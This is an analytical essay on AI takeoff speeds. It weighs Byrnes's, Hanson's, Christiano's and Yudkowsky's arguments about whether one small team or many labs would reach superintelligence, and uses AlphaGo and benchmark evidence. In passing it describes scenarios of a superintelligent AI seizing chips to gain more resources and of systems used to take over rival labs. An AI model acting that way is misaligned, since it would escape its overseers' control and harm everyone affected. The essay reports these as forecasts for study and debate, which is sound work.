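Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about the safety of future AI, has given the most detailed recent version of the small-team view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a small group to build superintelligence with almost no warning. A superintelligence is an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He doesn't expect it to be a language model, because he thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered.

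His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from there. There are dozens of theories of how it works, but none has led to a program that can do what it does.

Byrnes also uses the brain to answer Hanson's idea of a market of components. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and nobody has to develop a new version for each occupation. A person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, just by practising. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn in the same way, so neither people nor machines would have to do most of the work of adapting AI to each industry.

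He puts rough numbers on the scenario:

| | Byrnes's guess in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a human-level system from scratch | About one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022 |
| Work needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time between those two points | 0 to 2 years |
| Arrival | Probably 5 to 25 years away |

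Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, as requiring millions of person-years to make the same progress.

He expects so little work at the end because he thinks nearly all of it comes earlier. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but imitation is limited to what people already know. The new system would be more like AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, and nothing in particular would stop it from improving past human level. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. They would also have little reason to release early versions, because language models would still be better products and training would be too cheap to need outside investors.

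Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, and the critical part will be over.

He also challenges people who expect a gradual rise to say what would slow it down. The obstacle would have to let the system do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. A long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the slow part would be improving efficiency. The first working versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap could take years of ordinary research. Labs with large clusters would run the inefficient versions first, probably combined with language models and a lot of imitation. In that case, somebody with far more hardware would have a system that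 could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card was enough to run one.

For the AlphaZero comparison, the reply also estimates that training a system to play Go far better than the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as training it to the level of a skilled player, in roughly the top 2%. That increase is cheap if training starts on a gaming card. But if the first human-level system already takes the largest cluster a lab can afford, multiplying its compute by 30 could take years.

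### Why the cost of language models doesn't settle it

Byrnes agrees that today's leading models need huge data centres, but he thinks this is irrelevant to whether a small team could leap ahead. In his view, developers are using scale and labour to make up for a missing algorithm, so we can't infer much from their spending about what the algorithm itself would cost. Different kinds of network do get different amounts of performance from the same compute. His argument is a fair answer to the objection that a small team would have too little compute, but it isn't evidence that a vastly cheaper method exists.

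The record of language models suggests slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates of how fast their algorithms improve. In all three, the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold saving takes five to seven years and reaches the field gradually. Byrnes thinks this picture is somewhat misleading, and that where it holds, it reflects language models' dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

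Commenters on Byrnes's post offered estimates for and against his hardware guess. One put the compute of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. A small company can afford that, and Byrnes's own figure is about a fifteenth as much, at roughly 2 × 10²² operations. Another commenter started from the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Treating a connection as equivalent to one number in a network is a loose guess, so neither calculation is strong evidence.

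Others doubted that there is an undiscovered core to find. Researchers have built several different network designs that match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without substantially beating it. One commenter took this to mean that most of the gains come from scale. It could equally mean that the designs share a limitation that a new approach would escape. A commenter who had modelled deeper parts of the brain suspected that language models already do roughly what the cortex does, and that the missing pieces could be added to them. That would favour the companies that already have the best language models.

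Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. He offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, and compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that had long carried a million-dollar prize. A solution can be elegant and still take a very long time to find. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the algorithm on their own, and sees them as research aids, like search engines and code libraries. If he is wrong, the labs that run the most language models will probably find it first.

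In the comments on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models take in the whole structure of human ideas by imitation and then adjust it slightly through trial and error, whereas AlphaZero built its knowledge from nothing. He still believes people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but says he finds it hard to turn this into specific predictions. That makes his central premise hard to test before the new algorithm appears.

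Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, one team might not be able to keep it to itself. The low cost that lets a small group build the system also lets others build it, and Byrnes expects tens of thousands of individuals and organisations to be capable of training one once the method is known. He also expects progress towards it to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. The first team would then have no advantage in chips, and most of its method might already be public.

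Byrnes thinks being first would still be an advantage, because an AI that seizes some chips can use them to go after more. That advantage matters only if the AI becomes powerful before others catch up. Byrnes's range for this last stretch is zero to two years. If it takes a few weeks, a rival three months behind is too late. Two years would give rivals time to read the early papers and train their own AIs, so the take-off would be fast but not confined to one team.

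## The case that general ability needs many parts from many makers

Hanson disputes an earlier step in this argument, that one missing algorithm would be enough. He agrees that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's. AlphaGo Zero improved faster than everyone else at a single task, but Hanson asks how fast one system could improve compared with everyone else at the time, including other AIs, across tasks about as varied as the world economy.

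### One more tool

Hanson based his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky on the history of software. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms put lists in order faster than any clerk. Linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, can beat human judgement. People use both in a huge range of fields. Yet by 2017, decades of collecting such tools had not produced anything close to general ability.

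Hanson argues that programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Payroll software, for instance, sorts names and adds up hours, but a better sorting algorithm would hardly improve it, because most of the work of writing it goes into handling tax bands, sick pay and people who change jobs mid-month.

So Hanson can accept that design mattered a great deal in AlphaGo Zero, because AlphaGo Zero is a simple tool. He expects researchers to find more tools like it and doubts that they are close to the last one they need. He thinks even the team that finds the last one won't leap ahead of the world, because simple tools won't be enough for general ability. He admits that nobody can easily prove either view wrong.

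Dan Clemmensen, a reader, suggested that if people can solve most problems by combining simple tools, a program might learn to choose the combinations with a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's. Its team then wouldn't have to build each combination by hand. Clemmensen thought such systems could even work out the rules of chemistry from those of subatomic particles. Another reader objected that Go is easy to simulate, whereas physicists struggle to simulate even simple systems such as atoms. Clemmensen's suggestion is a serious answer to Hanson, but it needs a loop that works on problems much less suited to this kind of training than Go.

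### How large innovations usually are

Hanson had set out the economics behind his view in *How Different AGI Software?*, a March 2016 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability at almost every mental task that matters to an economy.) A small team working in secret can greatly improve one of a firm's products, and occasionally a single idea makes a big difference to the product's value. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large pieces, and large lumps are rare even within firms. Most of the value comes from many small improvements, which come mostly from detailed practice and only a little from abstract theory.

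Nations grow much more steadily than firms, because a nation's growth adds up the work of many teams. If a product makes up 0.01% of a country's output and a brilliant idea doubles its value, the firm may have its best year ever, but the country is only 0.01% richer. A country that refused to exchange ideas with others, however, would seriously harm itself.

Hanson wasn't surprised that a small team could make a big jump with a Go program, because its range of abilities is like that of a single product. An AGI's range would be more like a nation's. He expects AGI to resemble an operating system. Much larger teams write operating systems, using tools they share with other developers, and any one innovation makes less difference.

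Even game-playing programs can improve through many small changes. A commenter on the post cited a paper about the program that had recently beaten the human champion at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. AlphaGo Zero seems to have improved in larger steps, since two changes to its network added around 600 points each.

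To overtake the world, one small team would need an innovation that is very large, improves nearly every kind of work and stays secret for a long time. Hanson says in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that each of these is quite rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one major advance in a hundred has each property. If the properties are independent, one advance in a million has all three. A commenter replied that size and breadth probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would progress quickly. If every broad advance is also very large, the figure rises to one in ten thousand. Hanson's case therefore depends partly on how closely the properties are linked, and the general record of innovation provides little evidence about that for AI.

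A few innovations have been both very large and very broad. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson accepts that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the three biggest changes in human history: the rise of humans, farming and industry. But he notes that large parts of the relevant world grew together each time. The rise of humans is his weakest example, because early humans may have gained together but chimpanzees gained nothing. It supports him only if "the relevant world" means the human one.

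Hanson also argues that a system that grew from tiny to larger than the rest of the world would have to coordinate its enormous internal operations extremely well. Large organisations already find this hard. A single AI might find it easier, since its copies could share the same aims and knowledge, but Hanson is right that a small team couldn't settle this from its experience with one program.

### The citation test

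In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson offered two kinds of evidence, one of which was a second big advance directly after the first. Similarly, a single large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, because the estimate already allowed for an occasional one, but two in a row should change it more.

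The other was data on citations. Hanson drew on an article in the journal *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3, and so does a paper with 15 citations in a field that averages 5. In most fields, the scores have almost the same distribution. It is close to lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the scores form a bell curve.

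Hanson reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected to find no such difference between machine learning and other fields, but the post has no separate figures for machine learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the pattern was the same in every field, including mathematics, and that the most cited papers received a fairly small share of all citations.

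The main weakness of this test, as Hanson himself pointed out, is that researchers might cite a paper according to its rank among recent advances rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was twice or a hundred times as important as the next one, and every field would produce the same curve. Hanson thought this unlikely, but he told AI Impacts that fields might differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't reveal. He suggested the value of patents as a more direct measure. The near-identical curves are a reason to take the possibility of hidden differences seriously.

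Commenters on Overcoming Bias also objected that companies have good reason to keep their most valuable results secret. One reply was that people who call progress in machine learning lumpy point to published results, so published results are a fair test of their claim. This reply works for AlphaGo Zero, whose method DeepMind published, but less well for a future method that a lab keeps secret.

Small advances can also produce a large jump together. A commenter observed that many improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and that none of them produced any explosion alone but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. More generally, according to Issa Rice's wiki, a discontinuity can occur even when insights aren't lumpy. Citations measure the size of the contributions, but a race between labs depends on what the finished system can do.

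Records of performance are better evidence on that. Hanson told AI Impacts about a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He agreed that AlphaGo was a big jump, but thought it was in line with those of the previous 70 years of computing.

### Ability without complexity

Some readers of Hanson's 2017 reply thought he had overlooked that AlphaGo Zero's simple design replaced part of the complicated combination he considers important. Hanson answered that he was counting it as a step from N simple general tools to N + 1, and asked whether it was stronger evidence than that. An objector replied that tools differ in how much they can do. Hanson denied that this one gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. He had a good case in 2017, since AlphaGo Zero played only one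 game, while people used regression, an earlier tool, almost everywhere.

In the discussion, a reader who leaned towards Hanson then named two findings that would be fairly strong evidence for Yudkowsky: a confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. This reader considered AlphaGo Zero a single data point, but another counted it as the third or fourth, because neural networks had also transformed image recognition and the playing of Atari games.

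According to the same discussion, such a trend would require a series of insights. Researchers try variations on a design until someone has an insight that lets the system learn whatever they were adjusting by hand, then they repeat the process with the simpler design. If these insights stop coming, developers will have to make AI more capable the way they improve ordinary software, by adding subsystems and handling more special cases. Early successes don't show whether the insights will continue, since people tend to try the simplest uses of a new technology first.

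It is also hard to say how complex a learning system is. Program length is a crude measure. Counting the distinct parts, their special cases and their interactions might be better, but a trained network also contains a great deal that nobody wrote by hand. One commenter warned against ignoring training data, because any program could then be made to look simple by calling it "data" and counting only the small piece of software that runs it. The commenter concluded that data add less complexity when they are simple and easy to get, and that games from self-play add the least.

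### Language models as the test

Hanson and his critics debated this before large language models became prominent. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discussed a proposal by the technologist Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, such as translating documents or testing software, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that machine learning had repeatedly favoured training one system on a whole task over dividing the task into designed parts. He expected a single general system to outperform the collection at most tasks once someone could build it. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo agreed that superhuman services would come first but thought Drexler underestimated how far they would merge into something like a single agent. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of structure and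 that systems with a much wider scope would need a lot more.

The critics were closer to the truth about the network itself. A single transformer can translate, write software and answer legal questions, so developers don't have to design a new one for each job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Hanson acknowledged in *Foom Update* (2022) that recent systems with fairly simple designs had done impressively well on a very wide range of tasks. He added that design did not obviously matter more than it had in earlier AI, and that the best systems were only a little better than the second and third best.

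Hanson's case is stronger if we count the whole product. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of recent progress. Pretraining teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards successful answers, test-time compute lets the model calculate for longer before answering, and agent scaffolding is software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. GPT-3 relied almost entirely on pretraining. Labs have since added the other three, along with elaborate systems for collecting, filtering and generating training data.

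Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports results that show how much the software around a model can matter. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve another model by training it further. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special harness, meaning software that organises the model's work, and 44.7% inside Locus, a system from the company Intology, a gain of 10.6 points. Replacing the model made a bigger difference over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9% in September 2025, about 24 points below Opus 5 without Locus. Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8%, close to the score of Opus 5 with Locus.

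Yudkowsky's side can say that ability has grown for years while the basic network has stayed simple, and Hanson's side can say that the data, training and surrounding software have become far more complicated. Both claims are true, so the readers' test doesn't clearly favor either side. But it is evidence against a market in which a different maker supplies the expertise for each trade, because much of that expertise now enters a single network through its training data. The makers in this case are the millions of people who wrote the data, most of whom never meant to supply a part for an AI.

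Hanson returned to the subject in early 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many people. *AI Risk, Again* grants, for the sake of argument, that models trained to predict the next word might match or exceed human performance with enough data and hardware. He argues that a foom would also require the system to be very good at designing and testing alternative kinds of AI, and that even this wouldn't guarantee one. The chatbots of 2023 were far from meeting that condition. PostTrainBench now measures part of the skill, and scores have risen quickly.

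Hanson's forecasts have fared worse. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he expected progress to keep coming from many small steps. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, almost everyone had expected too little of AI, and Hanson's estimate now looks far too long. This counts somewhat against his view that intelligence is a mass of separate tools that each take time to build. It counts much less against his view that the gains will spread, because many labs can make fast progress at the same time.

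General ability could need many parts without needing many makers. Hanson's 2019 post draws on economists' work on when firms make things themselves and when they buy them. Firms tend to make things that need close coordination with their central decisions and are hard to specify in a contract. Training data, training methods and the software around a language model often fit that description, since a change to one can require changes to the others. A large AI company may therefore build most of the parts itself and keep them private. Hanson's argument applies much more strongly to a few dozen people who have one excellent idea but must still build everything else.

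## The case for rapid progress that many labs share

Christiano also expects many labs to advance together, but his argument holds even if one simple method is enough for general ability. He thinks somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of that method first, and that this version will be valuable enough to attract rivals.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, very likely. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about the essay, he described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. He disputes only that this would begin suddenly, in one place, in a world that weaker AI had barely changed.

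### A slightly worse version comes first

A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be easier to build, and Christiano thinks it would affect the world almost as much. Suppose a lab can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. By his reasoning, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed the world, because the profits in between would be enormous. The same reasoning applies to the version before that, and to military power, since whoever had the earlier system could use it to seize the later lab's resources. So the first lab to reach any given level should have competitors with nearly equal systems.

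Economic history also influences Christiano. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double: about 1,000 years for the doubling ending in AD 1000, 600 for the next, 100 for the one ending in 1860 and 15 for the one ending in 1975. A take-off that speeds up in stages would fit this history well. The last fifty years fit that pattern less well, because doublings have since taken 20 years or more.

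The jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress. Christiano answers that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because it only gives a reason why AI might develop differently. Christiano's answer weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but doubts that they will matter. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't slightly slower aeroplanes.

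Christiano thinks a jump happens if nobody builds the first version of a technology until it would already be a very big deal, but that people usually build it somewhat earlier. In 2021, he and Yudkowsky argued about Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing software. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano thought it was still useless and would improve gradually. Coding models have since improved through many releases from several companies, but Yudkowsky had also predicted imitators, so this doesn't settle much between them.

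### Whether general AI resembles Go

AlphaGo is a difficult case for Christiano's view, because DeepMind got far ahead of everyone else in a field people had worked on for decades. In a conversation later that month with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, Christiano raised his estimate of AlphaZero's lead over the earlier trend from about five years to about ten.

Christiano still thought Go supported his view, because hardly anyone had invested in it. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading programs before AlphaGo. Christiano expects a jump when a large lab takes over from individuals like that, but not in a field where large labs have competed for years and have already found the easy improvements.

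The two men came to describe their disagreement as whether general AI will be more like an innovation or an industry. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was an innovation because few people were working on the problem and the result needed a lot of improvement before it was very useful. Christiano thinks that by the time a technology has a very large effect, it has usually become an industry, with many people making small and fairly predictable improvements. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already well on the way to becoming one.

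Yudkowsky replied that a well-funded field can still have neglected areas. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything like it. Similarly, the world could be spending a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype is being built in a neglected area. He uses the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for important things that people could know but few do. If there is a secret about how to build general AI, somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million. Byrnes's missing algorithm would be such a secret.

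Yudkowsky also doubts that investors see far enough ahead. During the September conversations, share prices were falling because of trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese property company, which he had read about weeks earlier. If heavily traded markets react so late, he asked, why should companies fund every useful stage of AI on time? Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter to Christiano's argument, since he gives investors months or years to respond. The early history of aircraft is a better example for Yudkowsky, who needs cases where people overlooked a very profitable approach for much longer than a few weeks.

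Christiano expected spending on research into AI and its hardware to grow to trillions of dollars. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view, and think a jump more likely, if spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. General AI could then resemble Go after all, because researchers with new money could find improvements that nobody had previously paid for.

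### What would count as a surprise

Christiano and Yudkowsky had to be more exact about their views after a result in video games in November 2021. EfficientZero, a program based on DeepMind's MuZero, learned to play old Atari games from 100,000 frames each, or about two hours of play. In their recorded exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if it held up, falsified Christiano's view for present-day AI. MuZero came from a leading lab, and Yudkowsky regarded this line of work as the closest thing to a path to general AI.

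The first question was how big the jump was. EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky argued that scores were a poor measure. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would have needed to play as well. The writer Gwern guessed that the version of MuZero that needed the fewest frames would have needed about four times as many as EfficientZero.

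Christiano didn't find a factor of four very surprising. He guessed that methods for learning from so little play had improved by a factor of four two years earlier and by a factor of two the year after, so another factor of four roughly fit the trend. A smaller academic group, not MuZero's, had held the record for this task, with a program that learned to predict much more about each coming frame than MuZero did. EfficientZero combined similarly rich predictions with MuZero's search. Christiano judged that combining the two existing methods would have been enough to beat the record, which suggests that nobody had tried very hard to beat it.

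He said a big improvement would have surprised him if DeepMind had spent at least as much effort as EfficientZero's developers on this exact problem and made little progress. He might then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of success.

Yudkowsky thought this explanation conceded too much. If a line of research can advance suddenly because nobody has worked on it for two years, then the line that leads to general AI might have been neglected in the same way. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on that line being in the mainstream, where companies already make money. Christiano agreed that something like this was "load-bearing". He expected far more work on anything close to world-changing AI than had gone into language models by 2021, and more than a thousand times as much as had gone into getting AI to learn Atari games quickly.

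A major commercial use of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge Christiano's view. For example, he said he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work. So far the most capable systems have come from language models, which are now one of the most mainstream areas of research. This favours his view, though a better method may still be undiscovered.

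Yudkowsky found it harder to name an event that would count against his view, because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable until shortly before the end. He did predict that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best people at it. Christiano also expected this to take less time than the decades it had taken in chess and Go, so they had little to bet on. A forecaster who spreads probability over many outcomes loses little when something odd happens, but should also get less credit for it.

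Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano said losing would raise his probability of a hard take-off from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about crowded fields, because investment in getting computers to prove theorems had been low.

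Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcement, reproduced in *openai claims imo gold medal*, describes testing the model under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. By Christiano's own figures, the result is substantial evidence for a faster take-off than he expected. But it is poor evidence for a small team getting far ahead, because the model came from one of the best-funded labs, working in the mainstream of the field, and Google also reached gold that month.

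### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. In chess, for example, it counts an advance in 2007 as a jump of a little over five years. It found ten events that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress, including the first nuclear weapons. Its researchers warned that they had chosen trends in which they thought jumps were likely. Ten events in 37 trends is therefore too high a rate to expect of technology in general.

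The study still rules out the simplest version of Christiano's argument, that large jumps never happen in things people care about. But it can't show how likely a large jump is in AI, which may differ in important ways from bridges and explosives.

In an earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviews the reasons people give for thinking AI will be unusual. It found none of them convincing enough to put the chance of a large discontinuity above the very low base rate, though it considers the question open. One of the reasons is AlphaZero, which some people regard as a discontinuity in the ability of a single system to play several games.

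AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether that was true. It also hadn't checked whether anyone had previously put much effort into getting one program to play several games, or looked closely for jumps in other recent AI progress. Even if AlphaZero was a large discontinuity, one case among many kinds of AI progress wouldn't raise the odds of others much or help predict where the next would occur.

AI Impacts said it would partly change its mind if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Such a discontinuity would raise the observed rate of jumps and suggest that the many people who expect a jump in AI are responding to something real, even if nobody has put the reason into a good argument. Christiano sets a similar condition about earlier effort, and both he and AI Impacts treat a leap in a neglected field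 as weak evidence about a field full of well-funded competitors.

### If the key step has no useful weaker version

Christiano's economic argument depends on the weaker system being useful. If a system with 95% of the final design is useless, nobody earns anything from it, and investors have no reason to build it early.

Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction grows or dies out depending on the ratio of each generation's size to the last. At a ratio of 0.999, almost no neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A tiny change in the design can therefore make the difference between a pile of warm metal and a reactor or a bomb. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI may have a similar threshold.

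Steady progress beforehand wouldn't reveal that a fast take-off was coming. In the parable *uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a Gradualist and a Catastrophist argue about explosives. Its author told a reader that the point was to judge their arguments by what they knew, without our knowledge that nuclear weapons are real. Before those weapons existed, a Gradualist could have cited a long record of modest improvements and still been wrong about the next step.

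Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI, but he pointed out to Cotra and Yudkowsky that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country behind it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. This is a good argument against the idea that a small team could do the same, but a weaker one against a sudden jump by a very large project, which could also leave everyone else behind.

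He also has a more general reply to the chain reaction argument. People already improve AI steadily, so a system that can't sustain its own improvement can still add to their work. As AI's contribution grows, it should overtake the human one with no sudden change in the overall rate of progress. The threshold in Yudkowsky's model would then matter only for AI working alone.

Christiano also imagines measuring how long each AI would take to "foom" by itself. He guesses that this time halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the two-year system would appear about 13 years before the two-hour one and would have finished its foom long before the faster system appeared. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system must come first, but not that it must come more than two years earlier.

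Nobody has measured this curve. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would never improve itself into a superintelligence, however long it ran. The time this takes must therefore drop at some point from "never" to a definite figure. Cotra suggested that their real disagreement is about that first figure, which Yudkowsky expects to be short and Christiano expects to be long. Christiano conceded that if AI improved AI in the way AlphaZero improved at games, progress would be extremely fast.

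AI Impacts considers the possibility that general AI will be the first of its kind and "start high", just as aeroplanes started out 40 feet wide without passing through smaller sizes. It doubts that this happens with anything important. An AI with a new trait valuable enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in older measures, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. Such jumps are rare, though nuclear weapons caused one.

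Recent experience gives some support to Christiano's view. AI systems now do useful parts of AI research while people direct the work, and scores on PostTrainBench have risen in several steps. So weaker versions of an AI researcher are evidently useful. But this doesn't show what happens when a system can first do this research without people, which is the step Yudkowsky has in mind.

### If a lab keeps its models to itself

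A useful weaker version also has to be available, or at least visible, to people outside the lab. If a lab uses its best models only for its own research, rivals see no new product to copy and investors see no profits to attract them.

Yudkowsky expects something similar even without deliberate secrecy, because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology out of the economy. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but approval to sell it would have come a few years too late. Cotra answered that large gains could come from lightly regulated work that customers never see, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Christiano likewise thought AI would mostly go into improving hardware and software. These are good reasons to think weaker systems will be useful, but research and chip design are also the uses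 a large AI company can most easily keep in-house.

Slow adoption is a serious problem for Christiano's test based on world output. If output doubled in one year starting in 2030, a slow take-off would require a four-year doubling to have begun by 2026, with growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the harder it is for a slow take-off, in his sense, to happen first. Many labs could still share a take-off that doesn't count as slow by this test.

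A lab that keeps its models secret also gives up revenue that would pay for more chips. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a year of software progress was worth perhaps one doubling of hardware. On that estimate, a rival whose methods were a year behind could catch up by using twice as many chips. Christiano also expects large coalitions to beat small ones, because they can raise more money and hire more people. Yudkowsky objected that small software companies had often beaten big ones between 1980 and 2000. His objection is fair for products that a few good programmers can build, but weaker for products that need a huge amount of hardware.

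But the value of a year's lead depends on how fast software is improving. Suppose two labs follow the same path six months apart, and each doubles its ability after six months, then after three more, then after another six weeks. Ten and a half months after the leader starts, it has doubled its ability three times and the rival hasn't finished its first doubling. Progress is still gradual, with a slightly worse system before each better one, but by then the leader owns both. Christiano was describing a whole field that speeds up together, which requires the AI that does the research to be available to more than one lab.

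## What DeepMind's jump in Go took, and how soon others matched it

Christiano explains DeepMind's jump in Go by how little anyone had spent on the game before, and the records support much of this explanation. The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) examined how much of the program's strength DeepMind's hardware, data and staff could explain. His *AlphaGo and AI Progress* compared them with those of earlier Go projects.

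### Whether AlphaGo beat the trend

At its largest, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in a neural network. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and only one that definitely used GPUs, Facebook's, which had 64.

DeepMind had also published ratings for smaller versions of AlphaGo. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than a version of Zen improved that January. Across the versions DeepMind tested, adding hardware without changing the algorithms raised the rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took the program from amateur to professional strength.

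DeepMind also had far more people. Brundage counts 15 to 20 on the AlphaGo team and one or two on Facebook's. Some of DeepMind's team, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were experts in computer Go, and their expertise shaped the design. The team trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from an online server, though Brundage hadn't checked what data its rivals used. AlphaGo Zero later made any advantage in data less important by training without human games.

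Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the published ratings imply. Nobody tested this by running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like DeepMind's. He suggests keeping separate records for what a few people can do with a few chips and what a large team can do with many. AlphaGo would then hold the first record in the large-team category, rather than having broken the old one.

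Forecasts made before the win support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. About a year before the win, Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, told Brundage it would take five years at most. One nearly correct extrapolation is weak evidence, since others may have failed unnoticed. Progress had also slowed after 2011, so an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. Brundage allows that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend for small teams.

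Christiano's figure of about ten years is compatible with this because he was comparing AlphaZero's strength with the earlier trend, while Yamashita was predicting when programs would pass the best humans. Programs did so roughly when Yamashita predicted, then kept improving very fast.

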